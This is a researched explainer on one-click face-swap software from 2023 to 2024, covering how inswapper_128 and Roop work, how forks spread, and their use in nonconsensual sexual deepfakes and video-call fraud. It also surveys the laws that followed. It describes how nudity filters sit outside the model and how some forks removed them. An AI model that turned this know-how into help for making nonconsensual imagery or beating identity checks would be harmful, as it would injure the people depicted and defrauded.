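# One-click open face-swap tools and nonconsensual deepfakes, 2023 to 2024

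## How a face swap came to need only one photograph

A face swap replaces the face in an image or video with another person's while keeping the original pose, expression and lighting. The photograph that supplies the new face is the source, and the image or video being altered is the target. Film-makers use face swaps to put an actor's face on a stunt double, and hobbyists use them for satire. The technique became notorious at the end of 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, as Mirsky and Lee recount in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020).

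Face-swapping software of that period needed a long training run on a large collection of pictures of both people. By the middle of 2023, a home user could swap a face with one photograph and without training a model. The change came from inswapper_128, a model that the face-analysis project InsightFace published in November 2022. Six months later, a free program called Roop packaged it for home computers. The method is known as a one-shot face swap, after the single photograph, though some researchers call it "zero-shot" because it needs no training run.

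### A new network for every pair of people

The 2017 code used autoencoders, neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that compressed each face crop of 64 by 64 pixels from 12,288 numbers, three colour values per pixel, to 1,024.

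To swap faces, the user trains two autoencoders side by side, one on pictures of person A and the other on pictures of person B, and makes them share a single encoder. Each keeps its own decoder. Since the encoder has to serve both people, it comes to represent what varies in both sets of pictures, such as the angle of the head, the shape of an open mouth and the direction of the light. The fixed features of each face end up in that person's decoder. After training, the user sends a frame of A through the shared encoder and then through B's decoder, and B's face comes out with A's expression. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, write the operation as

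swapped face = D_s(E(x_t))

where x_t is the target image, E the shared encoder and D_s the decoder for the source person.

The squeeze in the middle makes the method work but also limits it. The decoder has only 1,024 numbers to work from, so it cannot reproduce fine detail, and the face looks slightly blurry. Allowing more numbers sharpens the picture, but Afchar and colleagues point out that the original person's features then show through, and the result starts to resemble the face it was supposed to replace.

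The other limit was the amount of training required. Afchar and colleagues put the training time for two specific faces at several days on conventional processors. Swapping freely among ten people would have required 45 separate models, one for each pair. *FaceForensics++* (2019), a collection of manipulated videos for testing detectors, included the trained models so that others would not have to repeat the slow training.

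DeepFaceLab, whose developers released its code in 2018, was about the most developed version of this approach. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into extraction, training and conversion. In extraction, the software finds and aligns every face in both videos and, if the user wants, marks out hair, hands or glasses that cover the skin. Training offers two network designs, and the simpler one, DF, is the shared encoder with two decoders. DF carries over too little of the target's lighting, so the second design, LIAE, also shares the decoder and separates the two people in a stage between encoder and decoder. Conversion puts the generated face back into the frame, matches the skin colour, blends the edge and sharpens the result with another network.

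Petrov and colleagues call the software's output cinema-quality, and visual-effects artists did use it. Quality rose with the size of the picture collection, and the software could handle up to about 100,000 images. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, note that such a collection often runs to tens of thousands of photographs from many angles, and that it is hard to assemble one of a person who is not a public figure. A classmate or colleague usually has not left hours of well-lit footage, as an actor has, so private people had some accidental protection for as long as the method needed such footage.

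### A face as 512 numbers

To do without the separate training run, a face-swap program needed a description of a face that it could compute on the spot, even for a person who wasn't in the model's training data, and face recognition already used such descriptions.

A recognition network must match two photographs of one person taken years apart and tell two strangers apart in the same light. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes the training method behind InsightFace's recognisers; Jia Guo, one of the paper's lead authors, worked at InsightFace. The network turns each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1, so every photograph is a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions. Each person in the training set has a centre on that sphere. Training scores a match by the cosine of the angle θ between the photograph and a centre. ArcFace's contribution is to lower the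 score for the correct person by using cos(θ + m) instead of cos θ, with m set at 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A photograph only a little closer to the right centre than to a wrong one still counts as an error, so training keeps pulling each person's photographs together and pushing different people's apart. Afterwards the developers discard the centres and keep the part of the network that outputs the 512 numbers, which are the identity embedding.

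Nobody can identify which number in the embedding represents the nose, but the embedding can still guide an image generator. Recognition training separates identity from lighting and expression for faces in general, as the shared encoder did for one pair of faces. Lighting and expression change between photographs of the same person, so an embedding that retained much of either would be bad at recognition. The embedding therefore contains mostly identity, and the generator gets everything else from the target image.

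The recogniser also gives developers a way to score the generator while they train it. They pass the swapped face back through the recogniser f and compute

identity loss = 1 − cos(f(swapped face), f(source face))

which is zero when the two embeddings point the same way. Because f is itself a neural network, ordinary calculus shows how each of the generator's weights should change to bring the loss down.

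Training with an identity loss alone would produce images that the recogniser matches to the source person but that look unrealistic, so developers add other terms to the loss. One comes from a second network that learns to tell generated faces from real ones, a setup called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Others penalise changes to the target's pose and expression. No real photograph shows one person with another's exact expression, so most swaps have no correct image to compare the output with. Developers can therefore include training pairs in which the source and target are the same person and the correct output is the target image.

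Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) show a trade-off between these terms in *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*. When they trained their model with only the identity and realism terms, its output's similarity to the source face rose from 0.47 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match, but the error in head pose nearly tripled. When they removed the identity term from a later stage of training, similarity fell from 0.41 to 0.21.

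Other developers built one-shot face swappers before InsightFace did. FSGAN, from 2019, was an early model that worked on people outside its training data, although *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports briefly training part of it further for each source person. SimSwap, from 2020, took an embedding from a recognition network and injected it into the generator through adaptive instance normalisation, which shifts and rescales the generator's internal signals by amounts computed from the embedding. *ID-Eraser* (2026) describes this pattern, extracting identity from the source and injecting it into the processing of the target, as the dominant design for modern systems.

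Recognition embeddings are convenient but perhaps not the best choice. A recogniser needs to tell people apart, but its embedding doesn't have to vary smoothly from one face to another. In *Smooth-Swap* (2021), a generator trained with an ArcFace embedding changed the identity little until after 400,000 training steps, while one trained with a smoother embedding changed it sooner. Slower training affects the developer but not the person who downloads the finished model.

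### What inswapper_128 computes

InsightFace, which Guo and Jiankang Deng mainly maintain, announced "single line code for facial identity swapping" on 28 November 2022 as a feature of its software package. The single line runs a sequence of separate operations.

The software first detects the face in the target and locates landmarks on it. It uses these landmarks to rotate and scale the face to a standard upright position, then cuts out a square of 128 by 128 pixels. This alignment ensures that the network always receives the eyes and mouth in roughly the same places.

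The source photograph goes through a recogniser instead. According to Shchekotov and colleagues it is a 50-layer ArcFace network trained on a face collection called WebFace600K, and *NAMESAKES* (2026), which uses InsightFace's network of that description for its own measurements, confirms that it yields 512 numbers. *ReSwapper*, an independent project to reproduce the model, documents what happens to them next. Write e for the embedding after scaling to length 1, and M for a fixed matrix stored inside the model file under the name "emap". The network's input is

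z = eM / ‖eM‖

where the double bars mean the length of the vector. The multiplication turns the 512 numbers into 512 different ones, each a weighted sum of the originals, and the division restores the length to 1, so that only the direction of the vector carries information. M is the same for every face and so holds nothing about any particular person. Its likely purpose is to translate from the recogniser's coordinates to ones that suit the generator.

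The translation works for only one recogniser. In its notes on the model, InsightFace warns that embeddings from anything other than the ArcFace network in its "buffalo_l" package give abnormal results. Two recognisers can be equally good at telling people apart and still assign quite different directions to the same face, because nothing in their training aligns their embeddings.

The generator takes z and the 128 by 128 target crop and returns a new crop of the same size. The new crop has the source's identity and, as far as the model can preserve them, the target's expression and lighting. The software then reverses the alignment, resizes the new face to fit and blends it into the frame. For a video, it computes z once and repeats the remaining steps for every frame. Many users then run the face through a restoration model such as GPEN or CodeFormer, which researchers developed to repair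 old and damaged photographs.

How the generator works inside is less certain. InsightFace's later article, *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping*, describes an encoder-decoder that draws on StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, and mixes in the ArcFace vector through adaptive instance normalisation. The article covers several InSwapper models together, so some of its statements may fit the later ones better than the first. Outsiders have had to work from the model file, which lists every operation and weight. That was enough for *ReSwapper* to rebuild the structure. The file does not contain the losses or the training pictures, and InsightFace has released no information on the losses, so Shchekotov and colleagues list the training procedure as undocumented.

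Anyone with the inswapper_128 file can run the model, but nobody outside InsightFace knows how it was made. This is why InsightFace calls it open-source while Pirogov and Artemev call it closed-source, though "open-weight" is more exact.

### Why it is fast and why it blurs

According to InsightFace's page for a newer model, *inswapper-512-live*, inswapper_128 has 138.3 million parameters and needs 174.7 billion arithmetic operations for each face. At 30 frames a second, that is about 5.2 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card of the time, has a peak rate of about 13 trillion. Real programs reach only part of that peak, and detection, blending and restoration also need computation, but the margin was large enough for an ordinary gaming computer to swap a face in a video at close to playing speed. The older method took hours or days to produce its first usable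 frame.

The small output reduces computation but also causes the model's most visible fault. If the face crop fills a square 640 pixels wide in a close-up, the software has to enlarge the generated face five times in each direction. The network has supplied 16,384 pixels for an area of 409,600, so each one covers 25 pixels of the frame. Interpolation fills the gaps with blends of neighbouring values, and the skin goes soft while the hair and neck around it stay sharp. Running the same network at 640 by 640 would fix this but take roughly 25 times the computation, or some 130 trillion operations a second.

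When the face occupies 128 pixels or fewer, as in a group shot or a poor video call, it doesn't need enlarging, so the fault disappears. Pirogov and Artemev's results are consistent with this. When they shrank swapped images to 128 pixels, the inswapper_128 pictures hardly changed, whereas those from a 512-pixel version of SimSwap lost visible detail.

The trade-off between speed and sharpness was specific to inswapper_128. *MobileFaceSwap* (2022) presented a lighter version of SimSwap's idea that needed about 0.33 GFLOPs for a 224-by-224-pixel input. InsightFace's 512-pixel model of early 2025 produces 16 times as many pixels as inswapper_128 and needs 12.1 GFLOPs, less than a tenth as much computation.

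Restoration models hide the blur left by the swap. GPEN converts the degraded face into a compact code and generates a clean face from it, while CodeFormer uses a learned dictionary of facial detail. Pirogov and Artemev found that GPEN could make swapped faces look comparable to real photographs. The pores and eyelashes these models add are plausible but invented. The models work only from the blurred face, not the source photograph, so they cannot recover a scar or mole that the swap has lost.

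The model inswapper_128 is very good at making someone recognisable but rather poor at preserving the target's expression. On InsightFace's own scales, which run to 100, it scores 86.9 for similarity to the source and only 63.3 for realism. Shchekotov and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of photographs against eleven other published methods and their own. Its identity similarity of 0.60 was the second highest, but this overstates its performance because the test used the same recogniser that supplies the model's input. With a different recogniser it scored 0.56, still slightly above the 0.53 of the researchers' own comparable model. Its expression error was the largest in the comparison. That may be acceptable to a user who mainly wants viewers to know whose face it is.

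### Where the method fails

Turned and hidden faces cause trouble at several stages. If the detector cannot find the landmarks, it cannot produce an aligned crop. In the earlier *FaceForensics++* work, rotations of more than 45 degrees broke the face tracking, and the team screened its videos by hand for nearly frontal, unobstructed faces. Even with a good crop, according to Shchekotov and colleagues, models of inswapper_128's general type produce local artifacts when the pose is extreme or something covers the face. A hand crossing the mouth is difficult because the model has no separate input to mark it as a hand, and the generator must redraw it along with the skin. DeepFaceLab users could train a mask for such shots. InsightFace's *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* advertises better handling of covered faces in newer models, whose weights InsightFace does not release.

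Swapped faces can flicker in video because inswapper_128 takes only one crop and one identity vector as input, with nothing from the previous frame. If the landmarks shift by a pixel between two frames, the crop shifts too, and the generated face can change slightly even though the person has not moved. Petrov and colleagues had met the same instability in DeepFaceLab and let users smooth the landmarks over consecutive frames. *CanonSwap* (2025) converts each face to a standard representation before changing its identity and confines the change to the facial region to keep video consistent. Shchekotov and colleagues name consistency over time as the next problem for their own 2026 model.

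The last limit is that the model alters only a square around a face. The body, setting and action come from the target, which must already exist. Mirsky and Lee define a swap as one in which the target drives the content, and they classify removing a person's clothes from a picture separately, as editing.

Unlike a nudification tool, which generates a nude body from a clothed photograph of the victim, a face swap puts the victim's face on an existing image or video. Someone who makes a sexual image with inswapper_128 must therefore first find sexual material showing somebody else. The body in the result belongs to that person, usually a performer, who may have agreed to the original recording but not to this use of it.

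## How Roop spread, closed and was copied

### A window around an existing model

A developer known as s0md3v posted Roop on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, on 28 May 2023. Six months earlier, InsightFace had offered its face swap as a single line of code, but only people who could write the rest of the program could use it. For a video, the program had to split the file into frames, run the model on each one and rejoin the frames with the sound. Roop did all of this and, according to its documentation, could swap a face using one image, with "No dataset, no training."

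Judging by the file dates in an early copy of Roop (2023), s0md3v had little to add to existing tools. s0md3v created the repository, the project's folder of code and documentation, at 20:07 Indian time. Within an hour it held a screenshot of the program's window, in which the user chose a photograph of a face, chose an image or video to put it in and clicked Start. The program could also run from a short typed command. In the credits, s0md3v thanked InsightFace for its library and models, and the free program ffmpeg for making video handling easy.

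s0md3v called Roop a "one-click deepfake", which was true of using it but not of installing it. The user first had to set up Python and several other components, and without a good graphics card the program was very slow. By 1 June the documentation for Roop warned that the developers would close questions about installation "without ceremony", because there were too many to handle. Many of the people trying it were probably not programmers.

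Other developers soon began contributing to Roop. Later versions could swap every face in a frame or only the one that matched a chosen reference face, and could run a restoration model over the result to hide the blur. In the credits preserved in an early fork of Roop (a copy that others can develop independently), s0md3v calls a contributor named henryruhs irreplaceable.

### What the stars counted

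On 29 May, one day after its release, Roop had 1,673 stars on GitHub, 1,307 of them gained that day, according to Changelog Nightly's *roop, YouTube-Bot, SkinSFortnite-AltiumWare, TikTok-Bot, Insta-Bot and more!* (2023). Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) listed 6,808 stars and 760 forks on 1 June, and Tech Garden recorded 8,281 stars and 932 forks on 4 June. By then, growth had slowed from about 1,700 new stars a day to about 500. Even so, after a week Roop had nearly two-thirds as many stars as DeepFaceLive, an established program for swapping faces in video calls, whose repository dated from 2020. By July 2025, Roop had 30,054 stars and 6,814 forks, according to *GitHub / s0md3v / roop*, a page in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects.

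*Trending on GitHub*, a ranking on the website Privacytools.io, explains that a star is a bookmark. Someone can star a project without ever running it. Forking takes slightly more intention, but many people fork a project and never change a line. Neither count includes people who downloaded the code without an account, found it on another site or used a web page that ran it for them. The figures therefore measure attention among GitHub users, not how many people swapped faces or how many did so without consent. The true number of users could be lower than the star count or far higher.

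Forks rose about sevenfold between June 2023 and July 2025, while stars rose less than fourfold. People may have been saving copies of a project they knew had closed, but the totals do not show why they forked it.

### Two versions of the closing notice

s0md3v stopped developing Roop in the second half of 2023 and explained the decision in a notice at the top of the documentation. The original page later carried a shorter version, but a fork of Roop preserves the earlier text. In it, s0md3v wrote that a developer with write access, meaning permission to change the project's files, had published a "problematic video" in the documentation. This happened in July or August 2023, while s0md3v was taking a break from the project. Two weeks passed before someone got in touch and s0md3v found out. s0md3v called it "a complete breach of trust" and had no interest or time to oversee "a software with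 such ethical issues".

In the notice, s0md3v doesn't name the developer or describe the video, and dates the incident only to those two months. A copy of Roop on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and programs, keeps the notice's link to the exact change that added the video. The user Lev1s (2023) uploaded this copy, *_ROOP_*, on 4 December 2023, so s0md3v must have written the notice between August and that date.

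In the later version, s0md3v cited only a lack of interest or time to oversee "this software" and no longer mentioned the video, the break or the ethical issues. Ecosyste.ms had the shorter text on file by May 2025 and dates the last change to the repository to 19 August 2024, so the rewording had happened by that day. s0md3v gave no reason for it. Anyone who visited the original page afterwards would have taken Roop for an ordinary hobby project whose owner had moved on, unless they looked through old copies.

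Both versions told readers they could still use the software. s0md3v left the repository online, and Ecosyste.ms did not list it as archived (made read-only by its owner on GitHub). Roop ran on the user's own computer with a model file stored there, so it needed nothing further from s0md3v. Its licence, the GNU General Public License, allowed anyone to copy, change and share the code. Closing the project ended s0md3v's updates and supervision, but other developers were already working on their own versions.

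### Extensions, forks and successors

One version, s0md3v's sd-webui-roop, added face swapping to a popular web interface for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The user supplied a photograph, and the extension put that person's face on whatever image the model generated. Users making still images no longer had to find an existing picture to put the face on, because they could generate one from a description. The extension needed only one photograph of the person, while the usual way to make Stable Diffusion depict a particular person was to train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts the model to one person's likeness, on a set of pictures.

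Another developer, C0untFloyd, forked Roop in June 2023 as roop-unleashed. That version processed files in batches, worked in a web browser and could preview a swap before processing a whole video. In 2024 C0untFloyd added DeepFaceLab's masking method for partly covered faces. Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,416 stars and 562 forks for roop-unleashed at the end of 2024. In 2026 a third developer, known as adutchguy, described *roop-unleashed-wip* as an "ongoing fork" with the same core face-swap process and a hand-drawn mask that follows the face from frame to frame.

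FaceFusion was the largest successor for recorded video. Its creator is Henry Ruhs, according to Product Hunt's *Henry Ruhs*, and he appears in Roop's credits as henryruhs. The repository dates from 17 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, so Ruhs started it in or just after the weeks when the video appeared in Roop's documentation. FaceFusion is free, but Ruhs sells installers for people who do not want to set it up by hand, a problem that had overwhelmed Roop's developers in their first week. It had 22,756 stars and 3,500 forks by May 2025.

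FaceFusion's developers also added an option called pixel boost to get around the 128-pixel limit. According to the project's *FAQ*, InsightFace had declined to release higher-resolution models for ethical reasons.

### From recorded video to live calls

Live face swapping is older than Roop. In 2021 a Russian developer known as iperov, one of DeepFaceLab's main developers, released DeepFaceLive, which places another face over the user's own during a video call. The Daily Dot reported that it worked with Skype and Zoom, and that a TikTok user in Russia had used it to appear as Arnold Schwarzenegger on a random video-chat service.

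DeepFaceLive at first needed a trained model for each face. Training took a long time but had to happen only once per face, and the finished model could run fast enough for a video call. iperov published a library of finished models. According to DeepFaceLive's page, the people in it were invented, "Except Keanu Reeves." Anyone else's face still needed a model trained in DeepFaceLab. A second mode, listed as "Face Swap (Insight)", removed that step and needs only one photograph. The name suggests that it uses InsightFace. The documentation still recommends a trained model for higher quality or a better match.

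iperov archived the repository on 9 November 2023, according to a banner on DeepFaceLive's *Releases*. The closure was not quite final. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to 8 November 2024, and GitHub accepts no changes to an archived repository, so iperov must have reopened it in between. By January 2025 it was archived again, with 27,443 stars.

By then Deep-Live-Cam had overtaken it. Kenneth Estanislao, who uses the name hacksider, created that repository on 24 September 2023. The program took a face from one photograph, as Roop did, and applied it to live webcam video, as DeepFaceLive did. An older copy of its documentation repeats a question from Roop's early documentation, "Looking for a CLI mode?", with nearly the same answer about running the program from typed commands.

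Deep-Live-Cam attracted little notice for almost a year. Then, in August 2024, clips of people using it to impersonate Elon Musk and J.D. Vance spread on social media, as Ars Technica reported in *Deep-Live-Cam goes viral, allowing anyone to become a digital doppelganger* (2024). Ars Technica called the results imperfect and quoted an illustrator who immediately thought of fraud and advised people to agree on code words with their parents. From 10 to 13 August, the program was first on GitHub's trending list, which ranks projects by recent attention, according to Star History's *hacksider/Deep-Live-Cam*. It returned to first place on several days between March and May 2025 and again on 29 March 2026.

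It had 39,728 stars in November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, which by 17 November 2026 listed 14,329 forks and 98,186 stars, more than three times Roop's total. The later record shows that the project was still under active development, with 138 changes by 32 people in the previous year, the latest on 8 November. Two of those people, Estanislao and a developer called KRSHH, had made 378 of the 548 changes since the start. Only 52 of the project's 1,054 questions and bug reports came in the past year, perhaps because the software had become more stable or because fewer new people were using it. It still relies on version 0.7.3 of InsightFace's package, the same version that s0md3v specified for the Stable Diffusion extension.

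### Consent notices and nudity filters

Roop had no warning about misuse when it came out. s0md3v added one three days later, on 31 May 2023, by which time the project had gained several thousand stars. The warning described Roop as a hobby project, pointed out that better deepfake software already existed, and told users that they "must get consent" from the people whose faces they used and must not hide that the result was a deepfake. It also mentioned, for the first time, a built-in check that stopped the program from working on "inappropriate media".

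The wording softened as other projects copied it. In sd-webui-roop, users "are suggested to get consent", and roop-unleashed has almost the same sentence. In the extension's notice, s0md3v also wrote that the project might add watermarks or shut down if the law required it. These notices had no force of their own, because a program cannot tell whether the person in a photograph agreed, and the General Public License does not make permission to use Roop depend on that agreement. FaceFusion changed its licence instead. In July 2024 Ecosyste.ms recorded it under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions, and by May 2025 it had moved to OpenRAIL-AS, one of a family of licences that forbid certain harmful uses. This gives the developers grounds for a legal complaint against users who break the terms, if they can identify them.

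A nudity filter, unlike a notice, acts on the user's files. It is a separate neural network that estimates how likely a picture is to be sexual, and the program stops if the estimate is too high. In sd-webui-roop, the picture came back without the swap and without an error message. FaceFusion halts after analysing the file, and its developers write in the FAQ that they "don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations." Deep-Live-Cam's list of required software in November 2026 includes opennsfw2, a classifier of this kind, but the list does not show whether the check is on by default. C0untFloyd, by contrast, advertised roop-unleashed as "uncensored".

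The filter has to sit in the surrounding program because inswapper_128 receives only the cropped face from the target, which is not enough to tell whether the scene is sexual. This would matter less on a commercial website, where the company runs both the filter and the model on its own computers and customers have access to neither. When the code is open, anyone who downloads the program can release a version without the filter. Each fork's maintainer decides whether to keep the filter and has no control over other forks.

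A program could keep its filter and still be popular. FaceFusion, which kept its filter, had 16,913 stars in July 2024, about seven times as many as roop-unleashed had at the end of that year. But a person who wants to make sexual images needs only one version without a filter, however few stars it has. The filters also address only nudity, so none of them would block an impersonation in a video call where everyone is dressed.

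## Use in sexual imagery and fraud, and the laws that followed

A face-swapped video usually contains no record of the program that made it. Most public reports of abuse mention only "a deepfake" or "AI", so it is hard to tell how much of the harm involved Roop and its successors. The evidence is better for sexual imagery than for fraud, because many people who made sexual videos discussed their software on a public forum.

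### What MrDeepFakes members used

MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, after Reddit banned the community where deepfakes had begun, and became the largest public site for sexual deepfakes. It had a video library and a forum where members traded technical advice and took commissions. Han, Li and colleagues collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023, without downloading any videos, for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024). They counted 42,986 videos from 1,880 users, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The labels on the videos named 3,803 people.

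The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, and 95.3% were women. The site's rules allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, defined as people with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram or a similar number elsewhere. Yet 271 of the 1,942 fell short, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders. In the commissions section, one buyer asked for a video of someone they described as their partner, and later thanked the maker for delivering it within a week from "just a few photos".

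According to Han and colleagues, most of the site's videos came from DeepFaceLab or FaceSwap, which both need training. Forum guides advised collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the person. A moderator had also written a guide to Roop and one of its forks, and the forum's starting page for newcomers linked to it. Members had linked to 141 GitHub repositories, including 13 forks of DeepFaceLab and nine of Roop. Seven of the nine Roop forks bypassed its nudity filter.

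This is good evidence that people were teaching others to use Roop for sexual deepfakes within six months of its release, but it does not show how many videos they made with it. The site had been collecting videos for five years and Roop had existed for only the last few months, so most of the 42,986 were probably older. Some members praised one-photo tools like Roop for simple scenes, while others found them useless for complicated ones, which fits inswapper_128's trouble with turned and covered faces. Han and colleagues describe a market split between quick, cheap fakes and commissioned videos. Sellers on the forum asked $87.50 on average. One senior member wrote that tools like DeepFaceLab and Roop let people with less time or skill make money from fakes, and that the fakes were no longer limited to celebrities.

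Individual videos with a named tool are rarer. In January 2025 the magazine WIRED described one whose maker credited a model hosted on GitHub.

Han and colleagues found that DeepFaceLab's maintainer and several of its paper's authors appeared to be active members of MrDeepFakes, a few of them with staff or administrator roles. Citing a 2022 newspaper article, Ding and Suresh (2025) claim in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that DeepFaceLab's creators built the site to encourage people to use their code. The forum evidence supports only the claim that some of the developers took part in the site. Han and colleagues describe no link between Roop's developer and the site.

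An actress told 404 Media that she had searched for her own name to see whether her artwork, her acting or her website came up first. She found face-swapped pornography of herself on popular video sites, with her full name and racist slurs in the titles. She suspects that the uploads increased shortly before a film she acted in came out in May 2024. At first she thought it would "blow over", but the same username kept posting more, and she began to wonder whether it was somebody she knew. The videos she described could equally have been made with Roop, DeepFaceLab or a commercial website. The harm did not depend much on the quality of the swap, since anyone who looked up her name for work could find the videos, whether or not they believed them.

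### After the site closed

On 5 May 2025, the operators of MrDeepFakes replaced its homepage with a shutdown notice. They wrote that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost too much data to continue. They said they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be a new version was fake (WUSF, 2025). One week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing nonconsensual sexual images. The timing suggests a connection, but the operators did not name the provider or explain its decision.

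Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the two events reduced activity elsewhere, using weekly counts from 4chan and two unnamed sites between November 2024 and September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the events, they built a "synthetic control" for each site, a weighted mix of its other pornographic categories that had closely tracked the deepfake category beforehand. Deepfake posts and requests stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and the researchers found no sign that the sites were removing material.

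On one of the sites, however, posting had already started to rise before the House vote, so neither the vote nor the closure can explain all of that increase. The two events came a week apart, so the method cannot separate their effects. The counts also stop eight months before platforms had to begin removing images under the new law. The data do show that losing the largest dedicated site did not bring a general decline. MrDeepFakes was not the only large venue even before it closed. One of the unnamed sites had 12,151 contributors to its deepfake section, more than six times the number of people who had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by late 2023.

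### From swapped faces to generated bodies

By 2025, people could get sexual images of a real person in several ways that did not involve a face swap. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. They read samples to build a list of the tools and roles involved, then used software to label the rest.

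The resources mentioned most often on 4chan were LoRAs, which modify image-generating models (13,834 mentions), and the models themselves (10,009). Guides that members shared led to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women and no men. Commercial nudification tools had only 284 mentions there, and members often reacted badly to them. But on Reddit, the researchers found 3,683 submissions that mentioned at least one of 54 commercial nudification apps. Two-thirds of these contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster credits when someone else signed up or paid.

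Members of the 4chan thread also taught others how to make images. They fulfilled only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image, but 71 of the users who posted under a name went from other activity to sharing images of their own. Of those 71, 40 had first exchanged messages with someone who taught the methods. Users of MrDeepFakes had taught face swapping in a similar way.

Face swaps probably did give way to LoRAs and nudification, as the two forum studies suggest, but comparing them provides weaker evidence than it seems to. MrDeepFakes developed around face swapping, whereas Medeiros and colleagues chose communities devoted to AI-generated sexual images. Their list of resources also has no category for face-swap programs, so their totals would not have shown discussion of Roop under its own name.

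Other figures also suggest a shift. A study reported by the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. Traffic to one widely reported nudification site rose in the months after MrDeepFakes closed. It received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator (2025).

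With the newer methods, the user also doesn't need to find a sexual picture or video to alter. As few as 20 photographs of the person can be enough to train a LoRA, and a nudification tool can work from one. By 2026 general image-editing models could do the same. WIRED reported in July 2026 that the nonprofit AI Forensics had tested nine popular ones on Hugging Face, and seven readily turned a clothed picture of a woman into a topless one. AI Forensics also set up decoy editing pages that produced no images. The pages received roughly 1,000 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in an uploaded photograph. The people in these photographs seemed to be mostly private individuals.

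### Live swaps in fraud

Police have documented face swaps in several fraud cases but have rarely named the program used. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had allegedly taken about US$46 million from men in several parts of Asia. Police said members of the group posed as attractive women to court victims online, and used face-swapping software when a victim asked for a video call. Deep-Live-Cam and DeepFaceLive can both do this, but so can commercial products. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported the same month that sellers on Telegram were offering face-swap services to scam groups in Southeast Asia, so some fraudsters may never have run an open program themselves.

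Remote identity checks are another target. A bank may let a customer open an account by photographing an identity card and looking into a phone camera, and software then compares the two faces. An attacker can replace the camera's picture with a face-swapped one. One-shot face swappers suit this purpose well because developers usually train them to produce faces that a face-recognition network will match to the person being copied. In 2023 Hong Kong police arrested six people in a case involving eight stolen identity cards, 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. Police said the group had used deepfakes to fool facial recognition at least 20 times. Again, they did not name the software.

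In its 2024 threat report, the company iProov named DeepFaceLive and two commercial products, SwapFace and Swapstream, among the tools attackers used most. It also reported that face-swap attacks on identity checks rose by 704% between the first and second halves of 2023. iProov sells defences against these attacks, and the percentage is little guide to their scale without the number of attacks, since a rise from 10 to 80 would be nearly as steep. The claim about DeepFaceLive is plausible, but it rests on one company's observations of its own market.

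In the best-known fraud case, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in early 2024 after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. Police said they believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, so it was probably not a live face swap. Nobody has publicly identified the tool, so the case is not evidence against Deep-Live-Cam, DeepFaceLive or any other program.

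### Sharing, making and hosting

Laws against sexual deepfakes differ mainly in the act they punish, and most cover publishing an image. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the images are real or computer-made. A computer-made image counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, which may exclude cruder face swaps. In England and Wales, sharing such an image without consent has been a specific offence since 31 January 2024, and the image need only appear to show the person.

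Someone who runs Roop at home and doesn't share the result commits no offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Britain closed that gap with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to do so. The government brought the offence into force in early 2026. South Korea went furthest, with 2024 amendments that removed the need to prove that a maker intended to distribute the image, raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven, and made it a crime to knowingly possess or watch one.

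In the United States, the DEFIANCE bill would let a person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to assault, stalking or harassment. Labelling the image "fake" would be no defence. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to press the House for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The House had not voted by early December.

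A right to sue is useful only to someone who knows that the image exists and can find out who made it. The bill would help people who discover an image late by giving them ten years to sue from the time of discovery. It would do less to help people identify anonymous makers. Over 95% of the 4chan posts that Medeiros and colleagues studied had no lasting username.

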